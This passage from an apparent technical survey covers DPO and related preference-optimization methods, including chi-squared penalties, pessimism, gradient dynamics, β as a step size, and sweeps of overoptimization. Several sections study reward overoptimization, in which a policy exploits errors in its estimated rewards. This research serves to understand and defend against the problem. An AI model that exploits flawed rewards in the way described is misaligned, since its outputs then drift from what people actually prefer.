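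Ji and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this combination of KL and pessimism. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is SAC/(βn) when β is above √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) when β is smaller. Here n is the number of observations and C is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any response's probability. If SAC/n is 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.01 at β = 1 and about 0.1 at any β below 0.1. They contrast this with an earlier bound, for a method without pessimism, that contains a factor of exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

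A KL penalty can therefore be adequate when another term accounts for uncertainty. However, the result measures the shortfall on the KL-regularized objective rather than on true reward, which is a more lenient standard. Its algorithm also needs to count how often each response appears, but almost every possible response appears once or never in a preference dataset.

### A penalty that tracks uncertainty

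Huang and colleagues replace the counts with the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), since a response that is rare under the reference will also be rare in the data. Suppose the estimated rewards have an average squared error of ε² on the reference's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on another policy's responses is at most

ε · √C(π)

An objective with a penalty of βC(π) can then overestimate a policy's reward by at most ε√C − βC, which never exceeds ε²/(4β), however far the policy moves. The penalty is a form of the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2.

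The reverse KL gives no such protection, because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. For example, a policy might move 10% of its probability to a response that the reference gives once in a million attempts, and otherwise follow the reference. Its reverse KL would be about 1.1 nats and its coverage coefficient about 10,000. If the response were a million times rarer, the reverse KL would rise only to 2.4 nats, but the coefficient to about 10 billion.

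The resulting method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), is the loss that Pipano and colleagues later compared with SquaredPO. It changes one line of DPO. With z = π(y)/π_ref(y), DPO computes the implicit reward as β log z, and χPO computes it as

β(z + log z)

The term z comes from the χ² penalty, and log z comes from a KL penalty that χPO keeps. A pure χ² penalty can make some probabilities exactly zero, which breaks the derivation that turns a policy into a reward. The KL penalty prevents this, and the guarantee still holds even if the KL penalty's weight is very small.

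For large rewards, the two formulas give very different ratios. Solving log z = 10 gives a ratio of e^10, or about 22,000, whereas solving z + log z = 10 gives about 8. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL penalty lets a probability grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β), while the mixed penalty limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 0.001 and an estimated reward of 1, all other responses have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The optimum gives that response a probability of 96% under KL and 0.9% under the mixed penalty. The mixed penalty therefore keeps the policy from concentrating on a bad response when the estimate is wrong, but it gives up nearly all of the available improvement when the estimate is right.

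### An example with missing data

Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this caution helps. One prompt has a safe response with reward 0.5 and reference probability 1/2. Two rare responses each have reference probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the model has no information about which is which. A fourth response has reward 0 and the remaining probability.

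With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both assignments of reward then fit the comparisons equally well, and training may arrive at the wrong one. The table gives the policies for that case.

| β | DPO, safe response | DPO, worthless rare response | χPO, safe response | χPO, worthless rare response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
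| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 62% | 0.1% | 56% | 0.1% |

At β = 0.05, DPO places almost all of the probability on an unseen response and lowers the probability of every response in the data. χPO makes the same error in estimating the reward, but the error has little effect on its policy.

With a well-chosen β, DPO would still do well here, since at β = 0.15 it gives the safe response a probability of 94%. To rule this out, the full proof adds a second prompt whose best response is only slightly better than the rest, by about 0.05 when n is 1,000. The policy can exploit this small advantage only if β is small, so no single β suits both prompts. With positive probability, DPO's shortfall is then at least of order 1/log n, compared with 1/√n for χPO. Halving the shortfall takes four times as much data with χPO, but with DPO it requires squaring the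 number of comparisons.

This result concerns very large datasets. The proven minimum shortfall for DPO at larger values of β is log 2/(16 log n), which is only 0.006 at n = 1,000. The example also assumes that the model can represent just two reward functions and breaks the tie the wrong way.

### The guarantee and its test on summarization

For χPO, the general theorem bounds the shortfall in true reward against any policy with coverage coefficient C. Up to constants, the bound is

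ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The middle term reflects excessive caution, and the last reflects overoptimization. With ε = 0.01 and C = 4, all three terms equal 0.02 at β = 0.005. Raising β to 0.05 increases the middle term to 0.2, and lowering it to 0.0005 increases the last term to 0.2. So β still needs tuning, and the best value depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. Setting β equal to ε avoids the need to know C, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C.

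The theorem assumes that judges follow Bradley-Terry, that the responses in the data come from the reference policy, that implicit reward differences have a known limit, that the model can represent the optimal policy, and that training finds the minimum of the loss. Even then, the number of comparisons it requires grows with e^(4R), where R is the range of the rewards. That factor is 55 for a range of 1 and about 485 million for a range of 5. It grows with the range because a much better response wins nearly every comparison, which gives little information about how much better it is. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee in general.

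The χPO experiments used the TL;DR summarization dataset and a Pythia model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries with those in the fine-tuning data for 512 prompts. The table shows average win rates and standard errors over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
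| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

In the usual DPO setup of one epoch at β = 0.05, DPO and χPO performed about equally. χPO did better with longer training or weaker regularization, and at β = 0.005 DPO collapsed while χPO remained stable. At the same β, χPO also ended with a lower reverse KL. Its win rate at β = 0.05 still fell by about eight points between two and four epochs.

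Most of the models were trained with a weaker penalty than the one in the theorem. To stabilise training, Huang and colleagues searched over variants of the formula separately for each setting. The values they list imply that only the two-epoch runs at β = 0.05 used z + log z. The runs at β = 0.005 appear to have used z^(1/4) + 0.1 log z, which reaches 10 at a ratio of about 6,900, much closer to the 22,000 for KL than to the 8 for z + log z. They say that such variants have similar guarantees with slower rates. If so, the rows for different numbers of epochs at β = 0.05 differ in their loss as well as in training time. DPO also had no comparable search. The experiment supports the general idea of a penalty that grows faster than KL more than it supports the particular χ² formula.

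### The likelihood term as a form of pessimism

Adding a likelihood term to DPO, as many developers already do, may be a simpler way to provide pessimism. The term rewards the policy for giving chosen responses a high probability. Three papers from 2024 argued that this term, or a close variant, guards against overoptimization: *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* by Liu, Lu and colleagues, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* by Cen, Mei and colleagues, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* by Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues.

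Huang and colleagues start their argument from a game between a policy and an adversary. The policy tries to maximize its reward relative to the reference policy, minus the usual KL penalty. The adversary chooses the reward function that makes the policy look worst, but incurs a penalty if that function fits the comparisons badly. Where the data leave a response's reward uncertain, the adversary can set it low, so the policy does best by avoiding such responses.

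The game becomes easy to solve if the adversary moves first. The policy's best reply to a reward function r is the RLHF optimum, which scores β log Z. The reference's average reward under r is β log Z − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π). Subtracting one from the other leaves β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the adversary's problem is to minimise

DPO loss + αβ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

where α sets the weight of the game relative to the cost of fitting the data badly. The added term is a forward KL. Apart from a constant, it equals the supervised fine-tuning loss on samples from the reference. Liu and colleagues suggested using the chosen responses in place of those samples, which gives the familiar likelihood term.

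The pessimistic guarantee applies to the original game, in which the policy moves first. The order of moves makes no difference if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. Sets of reward functions represented by neural networks generally aren't convex.

The four-response example shows what can go wrong without it. The set contains two reward functions, which favour different rare responses. Those responses have the same reference probability, so the likelihood term is the same for both functions. Training may therefore select the wrong function whatever the weight α, which then gives the same policy as plain DPO. In the original game, the policy could give the safe response, which earns 0.5 under either function.

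The failure in this example would disappear if the set also included the averages of the two functions. The likelihood term would then favour the even average, which gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5. At β = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the resulting policy gives the safe response 99.8% of the time. The counterexample proves that the existing guarantee needs a condition like convexity. Language models can represent many policies between two extremes, so the counterexample doesn't prove that the likelihood term fails for them. Experiments are needed to determine whether it helps.

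### Pessimism when the data come from other models

Both χPO and the theory of the likelihood term require some knowledge of where the data came from, which developers often lack. The responses in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. A response that is rare under the reference model may be common in such a dataset, so the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) no longer measures how much data there is about it.

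In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) instead measure uncertainty by disagreement between policies. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the same base model on each, using a slightly more conservative version of the DPO loss. It then corrects the resulting policies' probabilities to put them on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales the results to add up to one. If one policy gives a response a corrected probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.02, PEPO uses 0.02 before rescaling.

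Computing this for every possible text is infeasible. PEPO can instead draw a response from one policy and accept it with probability equal to the lowest value across the policies divided by that policy's own value. This takes more attempts when the policies disagree more, so the larger experiments used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

The proof gives PEPO a single-policy guarantee at every positive β, without needing to know the data distribution or C. It covers only the tabular case, and the required number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of possible responses. It also requires more policies than the two or three that were enough to keep win rates stable in the experiments. For one prompt with 100 possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 43 policies.

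Barla and colleagues trained several open models on UltraFeedback and compared them with their starting points on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, whereas PEPO's rose and levelled off. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not select its best version. With each method at its best epoch, the win rates were:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with likelihood term |
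|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5% | 70.7 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 1.6% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2% | 82.8 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 1.6% |

The comparison is between a group of policies and single policies, so some of the group's advantage may come from combining models rather than from pessimism. Generating text is also slower because every policy in the group must evaluate it.

### Failures that remain with unlimited data

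Pessimism addresses a shortage of data. The three-response example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO can fail even with unlimited data, because the policy has too few parameters to represent the true rewards. The responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The policy being trained has a single parameter θ, which sets the three probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ favours the first response at the expense of the second, which has the highest reward.

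The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant, and no value of θ makes them match the true rewards. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits the reward gap between them and sets βθ = 1. The second response then becomes less likely, although judges prefer it to both of the others. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ instead.

| β | Average reward, reference | Average reward, DPO | Average reward, RLHF |
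|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 1.002 |

A larger β reduces the error only by keeping the policy closer to the reference. DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction at every β because, near the reference, the policy can express only implicit rewards that are multiples of (1, −1, 0). Changing β rescales the θ needed to express a given multiple, but it doesn't let the policy express any other rewards. The χ² penalty wouldn't help either, because z + log z also rises with z, so fitting the same comparison still requires a positive θ. If the data had equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO would instead lower θ and improve the policy.

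The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an adjustable number that the loss adds to that response's implicit reward. A penalty restricts these numbers to combinations that would not change RLHF's first step away from the reference. In the example, the first two responses must therefore receive the same adjustment. Adding 1.5 to both and setting βθ = −0.5 reproduces the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 exactly. For large β, these values also give the RLHF solution.

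Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These results show that AuxDPO can help, but they don't establish that it does so by correcting the failure in the example. A language model has far more parameters than its dataset has pairs, so unlike a one-parameter policy, it can probably fit its training comparisons. AuxDPO's extra numbers might also absorb mistaken labels.

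Sometimes no Bradley-Terry reward function can fit the preferences. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) separate this problem from limited model capacity and limited data in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Under Bradley-Terry, if a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, a must beat c 88% of the time. If a beats c only 73% of the time, no reward function fits all three rates, even though the preferences consistently rank a above b and b above c. Wills and colleagues measure the mismatch by adding the log-odds around each triangle of responses, which gives zero when Bradley-Terry holds. When preference probabilities and model scores stay within fixed limits, any mismatch leaves a minimum excess loss that neither a larger network nor more data can remove.

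A sufficiently flexible policy can express any reward function r at any β by reweighting the reference policy by exp(r/β), so the lowest achievable loss doesn't depend on β. Changing β alters how far the policy moves from the reference, but not how well it can predict the judges' choices. The theory's guarantees concern those predictions, in particular how often the policy shifts the odds between two responses towards the one that judges prefer. Wills and colleagues caution that a good score on this measure doesn't mean that the generated responses have improved, because both responses in a pair can still lose probability.

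## Analysis of the training steps

The DPO loss can have many minima, some far from the reference policy. The minimum a run approaches depends on its training steps, and β affects these steps differently than it affects the optimum.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

Training adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one preference pair, that direction is

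β · σ(−βΔ) · [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to every parameter. The first term in the brackets pushes the chosen response up and the second pushes the rejected response down. Both pushes have the same multiplier, βσ(−βΔ). Its second factor, σ(−βΔ), is the probability that the current implicit rewards give to the wrong choice. This factor starts at 1/2 and approaches zero as the margin grows, so pairs that the policy already separates well contribute little. The reference policy enters the gradient only through Δ.

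| Multiplier βσ(−βΔ) | Δ = 0 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0048 | 0.0038 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.0007 |
| β = 1 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | about 10⁻²² |

At the start of training, a larger β pushes the model away from the reference more strongly. Once the margin reaches 10, the push has almost vanished at β = 1 but has barely changed at β = 0.01.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes this as the regularizing effect of β, with a larger β strengthening the update when the margin is negative and weakening it when the margin is positive. For positive margins, however, raising β weakens the update only once βΔ exceeds about 1.28, and strengthens it below that point. The multiplier is never negative, so a pair with a fixed label never pulls the policy back towards the reference, and a large β only makes the update fade at a smaller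 margin.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland's main result concerns the downward push on a token's log-probability. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities, p_j = e^(z_j)/Σe^(z_k). A gradient step of size s that lowers the log-probability of token l subtracts s(1 − p_l) from that token's logit and adds s·p_j to the logit of every other token j, so the most likely of these other tokens receive the largest increases.

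Suppose four tokens have the probabilities in the first row below. The other rows show the result of a single step with s = 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Push D down | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Push A down | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Push C up and D down | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.003 |

When training lowers the probability of D, the probability of A rises by 0.10, although D started at only 0.01. Most of that increase comes from B and C, which training did not target. If C was the start of a good answer, that answer has become less likely. Lowering the probability of A instead spreads probability over the alternatives.

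Ren and Sutherland prove for logistic regression that when training penalises one option, the most likely of the other options always gains probability. They call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the penalised option is less likely. Both conditions are common in DPO, because fine-tuning leaves the policy with peaked distributions and the rejected responses often come from people or other models, so the policy would rarely write them. Ren and Sutherland use the effect to explain why DPO often works better on responses sampled from the policy being trained.

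In the last row of the table, the chosen and rejected tokens are alternatives at the same position after the same text. The increases that favour likely tokens cancel exactly, and the chosen token more than doubles its probability. Squeezing therefore occurs only when the two pushes act in different contexts. They usually do in real pairs, because each response continues from its own text after the first word that differs. The downward push then concentrates probability on the most likely continuations of the rejected text, and the shared parameters carry part of that change over to similar contexts. The size of that part depends on the network and cannot be predicted from the softmax calculation.

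β scales the size of these steps through the multiplier, which fades as the margin grows. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that it fades too slowly to prevent squeezing. They point to pairs for which the predicted probability of the correct choice is already between 80% and 99%. At β = 0.1, a prediction of 80% requires a margin of 13.9. Training has by then shifted the odds by a factor of about a million, yet the multiplier is still at 40% of its initial value. They expect the problem to be worst at high β, but that holds only when comparing runs at the same predicted probability. At the same margin of 13.9, the multiplier at β = 1 has fallen to about two millionths of its initial value.

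One remedy multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a weight that approaches zero when the policy already gives that response's tokens very low probabilities. A vision-language model with 72 billion parameters scored 74.6% with the full method and 71.1% with DPO on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images. The full method also changes the fine-tuning stage and uses rejected responses sampled from the policy, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the weight alone.

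Two other works take the analysis beyond DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) applies it to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also pushes down poor responses. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole responses and concludes that penalising unlikely ones sharpens the model's entire output distribution. This happens because the gradient raises already likely options more than proportionally. Renormalisation alone would not sharpen the distribution, since removing probability from one response raises all the others in proportion.

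### The curvature account

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) track all the probabilities at once, not only those of the penalised option and the most likely one. They take the residual, which is the predicted probabilities minus the target (1 for the labelled option and 0 for the rest), and split it into components along directions in which the loss has different curvature, the rate at which its slope changes. To first order, an upward push on the labelled option multiplies the component along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − cλ, where c depends on the step size. A downward push multiplies it by 1 + cλ, so the residual grows fastest where curvature is highest.

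In the four-token example, the highest curvature is 0.33, in the direction that raises A's logit and lowers those of B and C. The curvature is only 0.013 in the direction that changes D's logit relative to the other three. Repeated updates on D therefore shift probability among A, B and C much faster than they change D's probability.

Luo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a classifier with three classes. They trained it to predict class 0 and then lowered the probability of class 1. Class 2 also lost probability, and only class 0 gained. Their remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient at a slightly shifted point so that curvature affects the step. When training lowers a response's probability, the shift must go in the opposite direction from usual. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method raised the probability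 of chosen responses and stopped the policy's most confident responses from becoming more probable. The theory assumes small steps and fixed internal features, but fine-tuning a language model changes those features.

### Shared directions, different weights

Pushing a response's probability down can cause squeezing, but DPO also pushes the chosen response's probability up. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) gives a condition for which push is stronger. It shows that any loss that depends only on the log-probabilities of the two responses moves the parameters along the same two directions, ∇log π(y_w) and ∇log π(y_l). Such losses differ only in the weights d_w and d_l they put on these directions.

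Let G_w and G_l be the lengths of the two gradients and ρ the cosine of the angle between them. For very small steps, the log-probabilities change at these rates:

chosen: d_w · G_w² − d_l · ρ · G_w · G_l

rejected: d_w · ρ · G_w · G_l − d_l · G_l²

When ρ is positive, as it usually is in fine-tuning, pushing down the rejected response's probability also pushes down the chosen one's. Razin and colleagues relate this kind of interference to similarity between the responses' internal embeddings. To keep the chosen response's probability from falling, d_w/d_l must be at least ρG_l/G_w, and to keep the rejected response's probability from rising, it must be at most G_l/(ρG_w).

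For example, take G_w = 1, G_l = 2 and ρ = 0.6. The weight ratio must then lie between 1.2 and 3.3. In DPO both weights equal βσ(−βΔ), so the ratio is always 1. The chosen response falls at 0.2 times this common weight and the rejected response at 2.8 times, so the margin grows and the loss drops while both responses become less likely. Changing β changes the common weight, and therefore the speed, but at a given point in training it cannot change the direction in which the chosen response moves. IPO also has equal weights.

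Adding a likelihood term with weight λ changes the ratio to 1 + λ/(βσ(−βΔ)), which does depend on β. With λ = 0.05, the ratio starts at 2 when β = 0.1, inside the required range, but at only 1.1 when β = 1. The same likelihood term thus protects the chosen response less when β is large. At β = 0.1, the ratio passes 3.3 once the margin reaches about 13, after which both responses become more likely. Chen and colleagues observed such joint increases with CPO, a loss that drops the reference model and adds a likelihood term.

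They propose reward calibration, which rescales the two pushes so that their ratio equals G_l/G_w, or 2 in the example. With Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%. However, the ordinary DPO run had collapsed, scoring 22.7% on ARC, a mostly four-choice science test, which is about the same as guessing. With Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO worked, calibration raised the average only from 44.8% to 45.3%.

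### β as a step size

The multiplier βσ(−βΔ) also determines how far a run travels. Kruzhilov starts from plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies each gradient by a learning rate η and subtracts it from the parameters. One step on a pair changes its margin by approximately

η · G² · βσ(−βΔ)

where G is the length of the margin's gradient. At the start this equals ηG²β/2, so halving β has the same effect as halving the learning rate. Kruzhilov measured the average size of the first gradients in real runs and found it proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range.

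A run cannot make progress indefinitely. The learning rate decays, the number of steps is finite, and random variation between batches eventually swamps small gradients. Kruzhilov combines these limits into one tolerance, τ, which is unrelated to the coefficient of IPO. Training on a pair effectively stops when βσ(−βΔ) falls to τ. Since σ(−βΔ) = 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), this happens when e^(βΔ) = β/τ − 1, which gives a stopping margin of

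Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The multiplier never exceeds its initial value of β/2 as long as the margin is not negative. If β is 2τ or less, the multiplier starts at or below the tolerance τ, and the policy hardly moves. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone.

Above this threshold, the stopping margin first rises with β and then falls. Setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, where v = β/τ − 1, and the solution is v ≈ 3.59. The peak is therefore at β = (1 + v)τ, or about 4.6τ, where the margin is about 0.28/τ. At the peak, βΔ is 1.28, which is also the value above which raising β weakens the push instead of strengthening it.

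With τ = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012 and the peak is near 0.0028.

| β | Initial multiplier | Stopping margin | DPO loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 424 | 0.36 |
| 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 464 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 275 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 51 | 0.006 |

To test the prediction, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from NVIDIA. The runs used SGD with a fixed peak learning rate of 0.0002 and lasted six epochs. The KL below is the reverse KL per response token.

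| β | KL per token | Mean margin on validation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 |

Deviation from the reference peaks at an intermediate β, as predicted. The run at β = 0.0005 barely moved from the reference, although on the usual reading of β it should have moved furthest. The dead zone is less sharp than its name suggests, since the run at β = 0.001 lies inside it and still reached about a third of the maximum KL.

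The formula describes the shape of this curve better than it explains the cause. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the location of the peak and again from the shape of the margin curve, obtaining 0.00060 and 0.00064. Both estimates come from the same sweep, so their agreement is not an independent test. The measured average margins are only about a third of the predicted ones, which Kruzhilov attributes partly to the formula describing a single pair. By the paper's rough estimate of training speed, a run at β = 0.002 would need several times its six epochs to reach its stopping margin. A fixed number of steps can produce a similar peak without any noise threshold, because margins grow too slowly when β is small and saturate early when it is large.

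Within the standard range of β, which Kruzhilov gives as 0.01 to 0.2, a larger β did keep the policy closer to the reference, with the KL falling steadily from 0.54 to 0.02. But in the threshold model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate if everything else stays the same, so a learning rate ten times lower would move the peak to a β of about 0.03. Lowering β within the standard range could then make the policy move less. All the runs trained small add-ons to models of three or four billion parameters, and the peak might lie elsewhere in full fine-tuning of larger models.

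### Equal losses, different policies

In the table of stopping margins, the run at β = 0.1 has the lowest loss but the smallest margin of the runs that escape the dead zone, because the loss depends only on βΔ. For the same reason, the loss at a very small β stays near its initial value of 0.69 even when the policy has learned to separate the pairs.

Kruzhilov deliberately produced pairs of runs with similar losses by making the learning rate inversely proportional to β. Under the threshold model, both runs in a pair stop making progress at the same value of βΔ, so their final losses are close, but the run with half the β reaches that value at twice the margin. The table shows the final validation loss and KL per token of each pair. HH-RLHF is a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers.

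| Data and model | β | Loss | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.81 and 0.28 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.72 and 0.12 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 4.06 and 1.33 |

In the first pair, the validation losses differed by at most about 0.005 from the end of the first epoch onwards, while the KL differed about threefold. The policy trained at β = 0.01 had moved further and did worse on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-adjusted win rate of 48.6%, compared with 62.4% at β = 0.02. A developer would not have seen this difference in quality from the training or validation loss.

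The coincidence is not guaranteed. On HH-RLHF the validation losses differed by 0.03 after one epoch and converged only at the end, and the training losses never matched. The explanation assumes that G is constant and that pairs are independent, but in real training G changes and pairs affect one another.

Kruzhilov proposes a loss that removes the extra factor of β, called the centered softplus:

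(1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2)

This is the DPO loss minus log 2, all divided by β. Neither operation changes which policy minimises the loss, so any problem with DPO's minima remains. The multiplier becomes σ(−βΔ), which starts at 1/2 for every β. With a fixed tolerance, the stopping margin is then proportional to 1/β, with no dead zone and no peak. As β approaches zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2, which falls at a constant rate as the margin grows. Kruzhilov found training less stable in that limit.

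The new loss, a centered softplus, starts at zero and reflects the size of the margin as well as βΔ. In a shorter version of the first UltraFeedback comparison, it ended at −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02, whereas the DPO losses for these two values had been almost equal. The resulting policies were no better than DPO's. With matched learning rates, eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 gave average length-adjusted win rates of 55.5% for the new loss and 54.7% for DPO, a difference within the noise.

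### What AdamW hides and what the learning rate can repair

Most developers train with AdamW instead of plain SGD. AdamW divides each parameter's average recent gradient by that gradient's typical recent size. Multiplying every gradient by β scales both quantities by β, so β cancels. The cancellation is incomplete only because AdamW adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. When β is so small that the gradients are no larger than this constant, the steps shrink with β again.

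Kruzhilov estimated the β at which AdamW's steps shrink by half. At the start of training, this threshold was about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 10⁻⁵ for a Mamba-2 model on HH-RLHF, and it fell by a factor of ten or more as the gradients grew. The standard range of β is thousands of times higher, so AdamW sweeps over ordinary β values should show little of the dead zone. However, gradient clipping can restore some dependence on β because it limits gradients before AdamW rescales them.

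AdamW cancels the factor β, but β still affects training through the weight σ(−βΔ), which differs between pairs. If this weight shrinks on all pairs together, AdamW's rescaling partly offsets the decrease, and the policy can keep moving after the raw gradients have become small. The tolerance fitted to the SGD runs therefore doesn't predict where an AdamW run stops.

With SGD, a developer can remove the dead zone and the peak without changing the loss by making the learning rate inversely proportional to β. The steps are then identical to those of the centered softplus with a fixed learning rate. The reported DPO loss still cannot be compared across values of β, so the developer has to record the margin or the KL. Retuning the learning rate also does not change the balance between the upward and downward pushes. If pushing the rejected response down also lowers the chosen one, a higher learning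 rate makes the chosen one fall faster.

The learning rate also cannot reproduce β's effect on the relative weight of pairs, because it multiplies every pair's contribution by the same number. At β = 0.01, a pair with a margin of 10 still has 95% of the weight of a pair with a margin of zero. At β = 1, it has less than 0.01%, and training depends almost entirely on the pairs that the policy has not yet separated, including any that are mislabeled.

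## Experiments that vary the regularization strength or the reference model

Theory predicts that a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference, but not how far a real run will move or when the movement starts to do harm. Researchers have studied both questions by training the same model with different values of β, and some have changed the reference model instead.

### The rise and fall of quality

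In an early large sweep in 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. Every run lasted one epoch and used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ with the RMSProp optimizer, which rescales gradients much as AdamW does. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 256 held-out posts, and the researchers measured the KL on the same posts.

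Under all three losses, win rates rose with the KL at first and then fell. Smaller values of β led to a larger final KL. The loosely regularized 6.9-billion-parameter runs often produced their best summaries after a quarter of an epoch, then got worse while the KL kept growing. Comparing final models therefore mixes the effect of β with the effect of training for too long.

The effect of a given β also depended on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones, wrote worse summaries and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model deteriorated less, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimization. The rise and fall also appeared when Rafailov and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on HH-RLHF with DPO and SLiC.

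IPO generally ended with a lower KL than DPO at the same β, as the loss functions suggest. The IPO loss in these runs was (βΔ − 1)², which is lowest when the margin Δ is 1/β. At β = 0.1, the gradient of the IPO loss with respect to the margin reaches zero at a margin of 10, where DPO's is still 54% of its initial size. The same β therefore regularizes the two methods by different amounts.

To describe the rise and fall, Rafailov and colleagues used a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

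R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the reverse KL, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the DPO coefficient. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If R is the improvement over the reference model, then for any positive b, a run that stops at a quarter of the best KL gets 85% of the maximum improvement, and one that goes to four times the best KL keeps only 61%. At 7.4 times the best KL, the improvement is zero.

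The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL, but a quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL, fitted about as well as the formula. The data are therefore better evidence for a rise and then a fall as d increases than for this particular equation.

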